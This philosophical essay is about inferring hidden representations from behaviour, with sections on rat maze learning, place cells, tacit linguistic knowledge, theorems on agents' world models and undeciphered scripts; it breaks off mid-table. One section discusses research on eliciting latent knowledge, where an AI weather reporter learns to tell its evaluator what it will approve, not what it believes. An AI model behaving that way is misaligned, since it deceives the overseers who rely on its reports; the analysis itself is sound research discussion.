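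This result is less decisive than it looks, because a lamp shone along the last stretch of the training route and a rat could have steered by it without a map. Also, most of the rats chose other paths.

Tolman's map partly escapes Skinner's complaint, because Tolman said what it represented. If a rat has a map of the room, it should be able to take a path it has never run before, and this prediction could have failed. But Tolman also distinguished broad maps from narrow "strip maps" that contain little more than one route. If the rats had failed to find the short cut, he could have said their maps were narrow. Skinner's complaint would apply to that defence, unless Tolman could say in advance which kind of map a rat would form.

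### Place cells

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recording from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, of rats moving freely on a small platform. Eight of the 76 cells they recorded fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space.

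The recorded cells were a candidate vehicle for the map. The recordings also met part of Skinner's demand for independent observation, because anyone could detect the cells' activity without first watching the rat solve a maze. Aizawa describes this as "coordinating" an inference from behaviour with recordings from single cells, and he thinks it is common in neuroscience. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what coordination consists in.

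O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had not shown that rats use these cells to find their way, since a cell can fire in one corner of a platform without guiding the animal anywhere. What the cells represent is also uncertain. *Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin, 2024) cites experiments in which place cells also responded to smells, touch and the timing of events. Neuroscientists have debated whether the cells represent where the animal is or where it means to go.

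### Aizawa's defence of abduction

Aizawa's main answer to Skinner is that respected sciences use abduction, inferring unobserved things from what those things would explain. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning explanation of the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They proposed that the pulse begins when positively charged sodium ions rush into the fibre.

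Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, reconstructs an experiment that they published in 1952:

1. They removed a single fibre from a squid. Squid have unusually thick ones, between 400 and 800 microns across, and this allowed Hodgkin and Huxley to run fine electrodes down the middle.
2. With the fibre in seawater, they lowered the voltage across its membrane by 65 millivolts and used a feedback circuit to hold it there. The electrodes recorded an initial inward current.
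3. They repeated this in artificial seawater without sodium. The inward current disappeared, and a small outward current took its place.
4. They put the fibre back in ordinary seawater, and most of the inward current returned.

Sodium ions flow from where they are concentrated to where they are scarce. If there was sodium outside the fibre, it would flow in and produce the inward current, but if there was none, the few ions already inside would flow out. Hodgkin and Huxley took the currents as evidence that ions had crossed the membrane, though they did not see any cross. The last step was a control, because the inward current would not have recovered if the sodium-free water had simply damaged the fibre.

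Aizawa distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation. In abduction, a scientist takes a hypothesis to have some support because it explains the evidence. Inference to the best explanation also includes a way of choosing between rival hypotheses. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the idea, meant it as an account of when a belief is warranted, and so required scientists to reject the rivals. Aizawa notes that Hodgkin and Huxley did not list rival explanations of the currents and then rule them out. He thinks they became entitled to believe the sodium hypothesis only after many experiments, each adding some support.

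This more modest account avoids a problem that the philosopher John Norton has raised for inference to the best explanation. Philosophers explain what makes an explanation the best by appealing to virtues such as simplicity, but they have to define each virtue using concepts that also need defining. Aizawa doesn't try to identify the best explanation, so he doesn't need these virtues.

But if explaining the evidence is enough to give a hypothesis some support, almost any hypothesis that fits the evidence has some. Tolman's map explains why so many rats took the path towards the food, and so does the hypothesis that they steered by the lamp. Aizawa defends the inference from explanation to existence by pointing out that an influx of sodium cannot explain a current unless the influx occurs. Skinner could agree with this and still deny that the idea of a cracker explains anything.

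Hodgkin and Huxley also had an advantage over Tolman, because chemists already knew about sodium and an experimenter could take it out of the water and put it back. Nobody in 1948 could remove a rat's map without changing the rest of the rat. Aizawa claims only that the example refutes a blanket rejection of abduction, and he says philosophers still need to work out when inferences from behaviour are acceptable.

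### Observed or posited

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscience no longer depends on such inferences, because experimenters routinely observe representations, just as they observe neurons. In the nineteenth century, biologists disagreed over whether nerve fibres formed one continuous net or consisted of separate cells. Better stains and, later, electron microscopes settled the matter. Scientists had established that these methods were reliable without first deciding who was right about nerves. Thomson and Piccinini believe that representations have likewise gone from being disputed to being observed.

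Thomson and Piccinini count a neural signal as a sensory representation if it carries information about something outside the system, if similar signals correspond systematically to similar external states, and if the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. A signal counts as a motor representation if it correlates with a future state of the body or surroundings, if the correspondence is again systematic, and if the signal causes the movements that bring that state about. They think experimenters have confirmed many times that neural signals meet these criteria, for example in cells that respond to movement in one direction.

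Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that nobody has observed representations in a sense strong enough to change the debate. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, and researchers infer neural activity from these after averaging many scans and subtracting the results of one task from those of another. Drayson compares this to detecting rain from puddles. An electrode in a single neuron comes closer to observation, but it records a voltage. To conclude that the voltage is part of a representation, a researcher has to apply criteria like Thomson and Piccinini's, which are a theory of representation. Drayson also points out that Thomson and Piccinini themselves write that behavioural experiments let us "infer" that working memory is representational.

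Drayson is right about the role of theory, although her standard may be stricter than Thomson and Piccinini need. If the criteria are correct and a signal meets them, the signal is a representation, whether or not anyone calls the finding an observation. But their approach offers little help with opaque representations, because a researcher cannot show that similar signals correspond to similar external states without knowing which external states to compare.

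Nanay starts instead from the ability to manipulate things. The philosopher Ian Hacking came to believe in electrons when he learned that physicists sprayed them onto a metal ball to change its charge. He thought that scientists can justifiably believe in something they can use as a tool, even if they accept no particular theory of it. Nanay extends this to mental representations, on two conditions. Changes in the supposed representation must directly affect behaviour, and non-representational processing of the sensory input must not be able to explain the effect. Snow buttercups fail the second condition because botanists can explain how they turn to follow the sun without supposing that they represent the sun's position.

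Nanay's best evidence for the second condition comes from an experiment with matchboxes by Robert McIntosh and Gavin Lashley. Swan Vestas and Scottish Bluebell are familiar brands in Britain, and the Swan box is 25% larger. McIntosh and Lashley made a Bluebell box the size of a Swan box, and a Swan box the size of a Bluebell box. People reaching for the enlarged Bluebell box opened their hands less than they did for a real Swan box of the same size. They opened their hands more for the reduced Swan box than for a real Bluebell box. Nanay concludes that the movement depended on remembered information about the brand as well as on what people saw.

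Nanay concedes that a determined sceptic might explain this as a learned response to the colours on the box, and offers a harder case. Someone looks at a cup and closes their eyes. A friend says she has moved the cup ten centimetres to the left. The person can still reach for it fairly accurately, by combining a visual memory centred on their body with a distance given in words. Nanay doesn't see how anyone could explain this without representations.

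Drayson objects that the experimenters in studies like these changed the objects, not the representations. They then inferred a change in the brain to explain the change in the hand. Hacking would not have accepted that electrons are real just because something physicists did elsewhere altered the charge on the ball. Other experiments act on the brain directly, and Drayson thinks work on engrams, the physical traces of memories, is promising. But even if stimulating a group of neurons makes an animal's eyes move, a sceptic can accept that effect and still deny that the neurons represented anything.

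If Nanay's argument worked, it would allow for partly opaque representations. He notes that researchers disagree over whether the representations behind a reach stand for the object, the movement or the goal, but he thinks all of these researchers can still be realists about the representations. Yet McIntosh and Lashley could design the matchbox study only because they knew size was likely to matter. An experimenter with no idea of the content would not have known which property of the box to change.

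Facchin is sceptical about one kind of representation, the map-like kind that Tolman's phrase suggests. On a widely accepted definition, the parts of such a representation must correspond one to one with parts of what it represents, and the relations among the parts must match on both sides. This match must guide action, so that the system does better when the map is more accurate, and must be able to do so even when the thing mapped is out of reach. The system must also be able to detect errors.

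In the strip of cortex that receives signals from the skin, neighbouring areas mostly serve neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin argues that the brain does not exploit this layout. In one experiment, researchers connected infrared sensors to the touch cortex of rats, following the body's layout in some rats and scrambling the order in others. The rats with the orderly wiring learned faster, but both groups eventually detected the light about equally well. Facchin acknowledges that scrambling the wires also changed which signals each neuron received, so the experiment did not test the layout alone.

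Place cells are harder to dismiss, because changing which cells tend to activate which others would presumably change behaviour. Facchin objects that a cell responding to smells as well as places does not correspond to one part of the room, which makes the map difficult to read cell by cell. This is weaker evidence against Tolman, who said nothing about how neurons would have to be arranged. His rats might have used a map that no single cell's responses could reveal.

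### Mediators and latent structures

A more general objection is that a causal mediator could do everything researchers want a representation to do. John Krakauer and William Ramsey build on Ramsey's job description challenge to make this case in a paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*. Their main target is Pohl and colleagues (2024), who set out *Desiderata of evidence for representation* based on information theory. Krakauer and Ramsey say that Pohl and colleagues overstate how much a neural representation helps to explain or predict, and that evidence for a representation should depend on how higher-level processes consume the state as well as on how reliably it responds to a stimulus.

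Krakauer and Ramsey accept that people have representations. The preprint *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, which also criticises Pohl and colleagues, accepts cognitive representations at higher levels but finds no convincing evidence that neurons have the same role. In the abstract of a talk, Krakauer reserves the term "representation" for what people need to think deliberately about things like black holes or Narnia. He thinks most intelligent behaviour does not need it, and remarks that an arctic fox does not worry about what ice is.

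Suppose six days of wandering the maze left some state, M, in each of Blodgett's rats, and that M made the rat take fewer wrong turns once it had found food. M would then explain the sudden improvement the next day. Adding that M represents the maze explains nothing more about that day's errors, so on this evidence Krakauer and Ramsey are right.

The two hypotheses make different predictions when the rat has to do something new. If M represents the layout, a similar state should help a thirsty rat find water in a Y-maze, and should help a rat choose a short cut it has never taken. If M only reduces wrong turns, we have no reason to expect either. A defender of mediators can posit a second state for the Y-maze and a third for the short cut, but this has the same fault that Skinner found in ideas, because each mediator's properties are inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.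 The comparison isn't conclusive, since the experiments used different animals and mazes, and no single rat showed all three abilities.

The representational hypothesis won this comparison because it specified the content of the representation. Tolman could predict a short cut because he said that the rats had a map of the room. If he had said only that M represented something, he could have predicted no more than a defender of mediators could. A hypothesis about an opaque representation has the same disadvantage, because it can't specify the content.

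Another defence of representations is that they let researchers leave out intermediate causes. Light from an edge passes through the eye and triggers a series of cells before a neuron in the visual cortex fires, and every step is a cause of the firing. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that neuroscientists justify focusing on the edge and ignoring the intermediate steps by calling the neuron a representation of the edge. In a related example from Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light because their response to light is what matters for vision. A description of causes alone would not favour light over pressure. However, Egan could accept this and still call the content a gloss. The defence also helps only when researchers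 know which distant cause to pick.

Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan want to move the debate away from single neurons altogether. As Sprevak and Fallon report, they think it went wrong by assuming that neural representation basically consists of individual cells encoding information in their firing. On their view, anyone who speaks of a neural representation is committed to a *latent structure* that governs the behaviour of the whole organism. Such a structure could take many physical forms, and in some of them what an isolated neuron responds to would hardly matter. Tolman's map fits this description well. A place cell that also responds to smells would count against the map only if the map had to consist of cells with one meaning each.

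This makes behaviour the main evidence again, and it offers the best chance so far of identifying a representation that nobody can read. An investigator might find that a single hidden structure explains many different actions before finding out what it stands for. But governing many actions isn't enough to make the structure a representation, since a fever does that too. Tolman's rats differed from feverish rats in that their choices fitted the layout of a particular place. To find such a fit, an investigator has to compare the behaviour with something in the world, and that comparison will usually reveal part of what the structure represents.

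The lever device from earlier has a latent structure that is easy to infer. In versions (a) and (d), the door's position at six o'clock depends on the lever's position at noon. If nothing outside the device carries that information through the afternoon, something inside it must. But an onlooker cannot tell from the door's behaviour whether the scrambled bit sets the door, as in (a), or the plain copy does, as in (d).

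## Telling apart inner structures that behave alike

Linguists face much the same problem as the onlooker with versions (a) and (d) of the lever device. Two sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, and a speaker of the language may be unable to state either set. Quine (1970) asked in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* what could make it true that such a speaker has one set inside rather than the other.

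### Quine's schoolboys

Quine imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English, one from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys at both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it and can state its rules. Neither guides native English speakers, apart from what they remember from school.

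Noam Chomsky and his followers thought native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it, which falls between merely fitting its rules and consciously applying them. Quine agrees that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since nobody could learn an infinity of sentences one by one. But he questions whether they unconsciously favour one grammar over another that allows the same sentences. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies without being guided by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes a similar point with a cyclist, whose movements fit complicated equations that she doesn't need to know.

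Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Quine objects to simply asking speakers which division is right, because the linguist is still looking for a test of what "right" means here and would not understand his own question.

Quine allows that the claim about speakers may be meaningful, but he insists that it must make a difference to what they are disposed to do in circumstances an observer can describe. That difference must go beyond which sentences they accept. It might appear in the inferences they are willing to make or in how they are willing to rearrange a sentence. He leaves it to others to devise the test.

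### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed evidence of roughly the kind that Quine wanted. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each of its hundred sentences joins one name to one predicate. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

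Suppose a speaker understands a hundred sentences built from twenty words, each sentence combining a name with a predicate. The speaker might have a list of a hundred separate meanings, one for each sentence. Or the speaker might have a dictionary with an entry for each word, plus a rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both kinds of speaker would understand all hundred sentences in the same way, so asking what the sentences mean would not show which kind a speaker is. To tell them apart, Evans suggested looking at how people gain and lose the ability to understand the sentences.

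Suppose both speakers hear the sentence *Fk*, which contains an eleventh name, *k*, and someone tells them it means that Mary is bald. The list speaker adds this meaning to the list and now understands 101 sentences. The dictionary speaker already knows that *F* means "is bald", works out that *k* must name Mary, and adds an entry for *k*. The dictionary speaker now understands 110 sentences, including nine she has never heard.

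If an illness destroys one stored item, the list speaker loses one of the original hundred sentences, while a dictionary speaker who loses the entry for *F* loses all ten sentences that contain it. The list speaker could lose the same ten only if ten separate items failed. If the illness destroyed ten of the list speaker's items at random, the chance that all ten sentences shared a word would be about one in 870 billion.

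Evans could therefore answer Quine without requiring speakers to state any rules. He held that a dictionary speaker has twenty inner states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause the responses to ten sentences. Evans thought that a complete account of the speaker's brain would settle whether those states exist. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because neuroscientists would decide which account of the brain to accept partly by checking it against the facts about learning and loss.

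Evans called having such states "tacit knowledge". Like Stich's subdoxastic states, they are not beliefs. The dictionary entry for *F* only helps the speaker understand sentences containing *F*, whereas someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it or feed it to an enemy.

### Davies's refinement

The calculation about random damage assumes that nothing else links the ten sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, retells an example from the philosopher Martin Davies in which that assumption is false. A speaker stores a list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which depend on two kinds of nutrient. When the supply of a nutrient fails, a whole row or column of cells can fail with it. The speaker then loses all the sentences containing *F* together, as a dictionary speaker would, despite having no entry for *F*.

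Davies's diagnosis is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore proposed a further test of what happens when a speaker revises a meaning. If both speakers discover from one sentence that *F* means "has a shaved head", the dictionary speaker changes one entry and reinterprets all ten sentences, but nothing in the grid carries the correction from one cell to the next. Evans's learning test also counts against the grid, since no nutrient could give a speaker the meanings of nine unheard sentences.

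Revision can also distinguish two kinds of dictionary, one that lists the rule for combining words as a separate item and one that repeats the rule in each predicate's entry. Learning a name or losing a predicate affects both in the same way. Suppose, though, that the speakers find out that joining a name to a predicate describes the past, so that *Fa* means that John *was* bald. The first dictionary then needs one change, the second needs ten and the list needs a hundred.

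Wright objects that all this evidence concerns causal structure. A linguist could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single brain state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This would explain why the speaker loses understanding of those sentences together, without implying that the state means anything. Wright also points out that Evans counted twenty states for a theory with twenty-one items. The remaining item, the rule for combining words, has no state of its own, although the theory could not work without it. Wright takes this as a sign that the theory does something other than list the speaker's dispositions.

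Wright's objection is more convincing for loss than for learning. A state that merely takes part in understanding every sentence with *k* would not explain why the speaker takes the nine new ones to be about Mary. A critic could reply that the state simply causes the correct responses, as a causal mediator would. The blog post raises a similar doubt about revision. A mechanism might spread corrections from one sentence to another without handling information in any interesting sense, and the post expresses doubt that Davies can pass the "job description test" of showing otherwise. Wright suggests treating speakers as we might treat homing pigeons, by first writing a program that could do what they do and then finding out how their bodies implement it. He admits that philosophers would still have to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information.

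These tests could help with an opaque representation because some of them don't require knowing what *F* means. If a speaker stops responding to exactly those sentences that contain a particular sound, that is evidence of an inner part connected with that sound. The investigator would then know roughly how the speaker's knowledge was divided, but not what any part represented.

### What capable agents must have learned

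Evans's tests compare two hypotheses about one speaker. Some AI researchers have asked more generally whether a system that behaves well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because an agent can respond to the world directly and use it as "its own best model". Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind count against this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term *world model* that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. In the theorems, the term means a set of probabilities for how the world behaves.

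*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision that earns a score. An experimenter may change any variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, for example by adding five degrees to every temperature, and may mix such changes at random. The agent has to choose well after every change, given what the experimenter has done.

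They also assume that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the score depends, and that the best policy isn't the same in every environment. For almost all environments that meet these conditions, an optimal agent's policies determine the causal network of everything that affects the score. If the agent's expected score can fall short of the best by up to δ, the recovered probabilities may be slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. The maximum error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

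The changes make it possible to work out what causes what. A low barometer reading and rain go together whichever causes the other. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that still chooses well must stop treating the reading as a sign of rain, and we can infer from its choice that the needle does not cause the weather.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and does not act at random. It can pursue goals of *depth* up to *n*, which consist of a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its probability of success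 is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* of each such probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In the proof, an investigator offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a robot pushing a sticky door, and each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The robot has to push the door ten times, and the investigator lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

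When *r* is 6, the better choice is "more than six", which has a probability of about 65%. When *r* is 7, the better choice is "at most seven", at about 62%. An ideal robot therefore switches goals between 6 and 7. An investigator who sees the switch there can infer that the door opens on between 64% and 74% of pushes, without having seen it open. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, this range would be about one percentage point wide.

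The bound also covers agents that make mistakes. If *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error for a probability of 70% is about 7 percentage points. The maximum error is almost the same for an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate if *n* is 10,001. But for a rare outcome with a probability of 0.1%, the maximum error in the first case is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could be competent without knowing much about that outcome.

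Richens and colleagues also prove that the result requires an agent that looks ahead. The policy of an agent that cares only about its next step reveals nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal, because such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

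### Stored or only implied

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and the investigator could use bets to extract accurate probabilities from it. Yet none of its entries is a probability, and nothing in it consults a model. Similarly, Evans's list speaker has no entry for *F*, but an observer could work out what *F* means from the hundred meanings on the list.

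In practice, no agent could store such a table for long goals. With 20 states, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten target states, so an agent that can handle all of them almost certainly uses something more compact. Quine gave the same reason for thinking that speakers build sentences from parts. This is an inference to the best explanation of how the agent handles so many sequences, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. We also can't infer which compact structure the agent has, because several could produce the same policy.

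The theorem also does not show where the model is or what structure carries it. A network's activations determine its policy, so the information must be in them somewhere, but Richens and colleagues use only the agent's behaviour. They thereby avoid an ambiguity that can arise when researchers train a probe to find a model in the activations, where it can be unclear whether the recovered model was in the agent, in the probe or partly in each.

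They also recover the true probabilities, which may differ from the ones a mistaken agent would act on. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues point out that one might assign them even to an agent that acted at random. To recover an agent's own model, they would have to assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it. In either case, the investigator has to set goals in terms of known states, so the recovered model is in the investigator's vocabulary and could not reveal a category that the agent used but the investigator lacked.

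One reply, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses some of the technical limits of the 2025 proof. It extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, because its proof needs only goals composed of two different subgoals. Neither change helps determine whether the agent stores the model or only behaves as if it did.

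### Asking the agent

If an agent has learned an accurate model, an obvious way to find out what the model contains is to ask the agent. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves that one natural approach cannot guarantee success.

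Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, although it affects the measurements, so both the reporter and the developers have to infer it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the reading before rewarding it. To reward an answer about sunshine, they have to rely on their own best guess or on some other evaluator.

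Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the two coincide. They derive this from Richens and Everitt's theorem, so their result depends on its assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan partly relaxed one of those assumptions in 2025 by allowing the agent's decision to affect the environment.

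If developers train a reporter by rewarding true answers, a strategy other than answering truthfully can earn exactly the same rewards. Suppose the evaluator calls every warm, dry day sunny, and this is always correct in the training region. The developers later use the reporter in a region where strong winds raise dust that hides the sun. The reporter's model of the weather includes this effect, but the evaluator ignores wind.

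| Day | Is it sunny? | Evaluator's judgement | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, light wind | Yes | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training: cold and wet | No | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| New region: warm, dry, strong wind | No | Sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

The *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer it predicts the evaluator will approve. During training, it is as hard to tell apart from the honest reporter as Quine's schoolboys are from each other. Unlike the schoolboys, the two reporters eventually give different answers, but only on questions the evaluator gets wrong.

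The proof generalises this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, rewarding the most probable true answer and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies there. If the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere, the two goals favour different policies outside training. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that are optimal in training may therefore produce an agent that pursues either goal. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that maximises its reward is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. Random mistakes are less harmful because the agent can't predict them, so honesty may still earn the most reward.

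Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result shows that training on feedback cannot guarantee an honest agent. It does not show that such training never produces one, or even that it rarely does. Some feature of the network or the training method might favour honesty, although the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Developers could base their feedback on the agent's internal states as well as its behaviour, for example by training another model to describe the agent's activations. That would help only if they could tell correct descriptions from ones that merely sounded right.

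Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question picks out one of them. They raise but set aside the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. An opaque representation poses the opposite problem, because the agent's model would contain a variable that the developers did not know how to ask about.

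## Evidence of writing in undeciphered scripts

Scholars of ancient scripts cannot question the people who wrote them, and they often have to judge whether marks are writing before anyone can read them. In a few cases, a later decipherment has shown who judged correctly.

Undeciphered marks may have three distinct properties. They may be *ordered*, so that each mark depends partly on its neighbours. They may be *symbols*, which stand for something. They may also *record a language*, so that a trained reader could turn them back into particular words. Patterned brickwork, for example, is ordered but stands for nothing, while a coat of arms consists of symbols but nobody can read it aloud as a sentence.

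### Kober and Linear B

Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete in 1900 and found clay tablets in a script he named Linear B. Another team found about 600 more at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1939. The tablets clearly carried symbols. Many show a horse, a chariot or a woman next to strokes and circles that look like numbers, and some lists end in a total. Kober (1948) pointed out in *The Minoan Scripts* that the few complete lists added up correctly, which confirmed the values of the number signs without any knowledge of the language.

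Linear B also had about 89 signs that appeared in groups, like letters in words. In *The Decipherment of Linear B*, Chadwick (1970) explains that 89 signs are far too few for a system with one sign per word and too many for an alphabet, so each sign probably stood for a syllable.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to guess at the signs' sounds. She noticed that words tended to end in different signs in different kinds of list. A word written ABCD in one kind would appear as ABCE in a second, and as ABX on some tablets of a third. Other words changed in the same way, so regularly that she could predict their forms. She concluded that the language was probably inflected, meaning that its words changed their endings to suit their grammatical role, as Latin words do.

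Kober also used this to infer how the sounds of some signs were related. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* gives the example of the Italian words *buono* and *buona*, which a syllabic script would write as *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. Their last signs would look unrelated although both syllables begin with *n*. Kober reasoned that C and X likewise shared a consonant and differed in their vowel. She arranged ten signs in a table of five consonants and two vowels, without identifying any of the consonants or vowels. She warned that the table depended on three assumptions she could not prove, but thought that a larger table might support them if its parts confirmed one another.

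### What the decipherment confirmed

Michael Ventris, an architect, built a much larger table from word endings, spelling variants and scribes' corrections. In 1952 he guessed that some of Kober's words were the names of Cretan towns. He had reason to think that one word began with *a* and had *ni* as its third sign, which suggested *a-mi-ni-so*, the harbour town of Amnisos. Each sound he assigned to a sign fixed part of the sound of every other sign in the same row or column. He then read the next word as *ko-no-so*, or Knossos, and soon found Greek words, although he had expected a language related to Etruscan.

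The name Knossos illustrates Kober's pattern. The adjective "Knossian" is *ko-no-si-jo* in the masculine (her ABCD) and *ko-no-si-ja* in the feminine (ABCE), and the town is *ko-no-so* (ABX). The signs *si* (C) and *so* (X) do share a consonant. Wheeler, in *Charting the Unknown*, compared Kober's published table with the sounds now accepted and found that Kober had placed all ten signs correctly. Kober's placements of ten more signs, in a private notebook, were less accurate.

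Kober's analysis of the pattern remained valid even though she mistook the three forms for cases of a noun. They were a place name and two adjectives made from it. Ventris wrote to her in 1948 that the endings were "alternative name-formations" and not inflection. This was closer to the truth about these words, though the adjectives do change their endings for gender.

The best confirmation came in 1953 from a newly discovered tablet at Pylos. Read with Ventris's sound values, one word on it was *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods", and beside it were a drawing of a three-legged vessel and the number 2. Some classicists still objected that Ventris's spelling rules were loose enough to produce Greek from anything. Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G. F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis*, quotes one critic's story of an Oxford scholar who used the rules to turn the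 names of his dinner companions into those of Greek gods. Palaima thinks the story is invented, but people do find words in marks that don't contain any. In 1930, for example, the archaeologist Axel Persson read the name of Poseidon on a jar from Asine in Greece. Chadwick reports that Ventris later examined the jar and decided the marks were not writing, partly because they tailed off into decorative curves.

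Kober had good evidence of a language before anyone could translate a word of it, which counts against Davidson's doubt that anyone could recognise a language without translating it.

### The case against an Indus script

The Indus civilisation flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and northwestern India. It left several thousand short inscriptions, mostly on seals and small tablets, and nobody has deciphered them. Most scholars had assumed that the inscriptions were writing, but Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004) argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* that they recorded no language. They accepted that the signs were symbols and compared them with Near Eastern emblems that had religious, political and social uses but did not encode speech.

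Farmer and colleagues' main evidence was that the inscriptions are so short. They put the longest at 17 signs and the average at under 4.6. Defenders of the script had suggested that longer texts were written on materials that rotted away. Farmer and colleagues replied that no known literate society had written long texts on perishable materials without also leaving some on durable ones. They offered $10,000 for a single inscription that would prove them wrong, which had to have at least 50 signs distributed as in a true script. Two decades later, *Rerouting Connection* (2025) still gave the longest text as 17 signs.

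Another argument was that many Indus signs are very rare, and some occur only once. A script that spells out sounds reuses the same signs, so it would be odd for a sign for a syllable to appear only once in thousands of inscriptions, whereas the emblem of a minor god or a short-lived office could easily be that rare.

Neither argument is conclusive. A seal inscription that gives only an official's name will be short in any script, so the argument from length depends on the absence of longer texts elsewhere. Accounts in proto-cuneiform and proto-Elamite, which many scholars regard as forerunners of writing, are longer than any Indus text, so length is a poor guide to whether signs record speech. Rare signs are normal in scripts with signs for whole words, such as Chinese. The number of rare signs also depends on who compiles the sign list. Chadwick notes that even in Linear B, scholars could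 not always tell a rare sign from a variant of a common one.

### Conditional entropy

In 2009, Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, replied with a statistical test. They reasoned that a language is neither random nor rigid. Many words can follow "the", but not all of them. *Conditional entropy* measures how uncertain the next sign is, on average, to someone who has just seen the current one:

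C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j|i) log P(j|i)

Here P(i) is the frequency of sign i, and P(j|i) is the probability that sign j immediately follows i. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats.

Suppose a system has two equally common signs, A and B. If they always alternate, the next sign is certain and C is 0. If both signs are always equally likely to come next, C is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two signs. If the next sign differs from the current one three times out of four, C is −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼), or about 0.81 bits.

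Rao and colleagues calculated C for 417 Indus signs and nine kinds of comparison material, using smoothing to reduce the effect of different sample sizes.

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Indus inscriptions | 7,000 signs in 1,548 lines |
| English, by word and by character | About 1 million words |
| Sanskrit hymns | About 65,000 characters |
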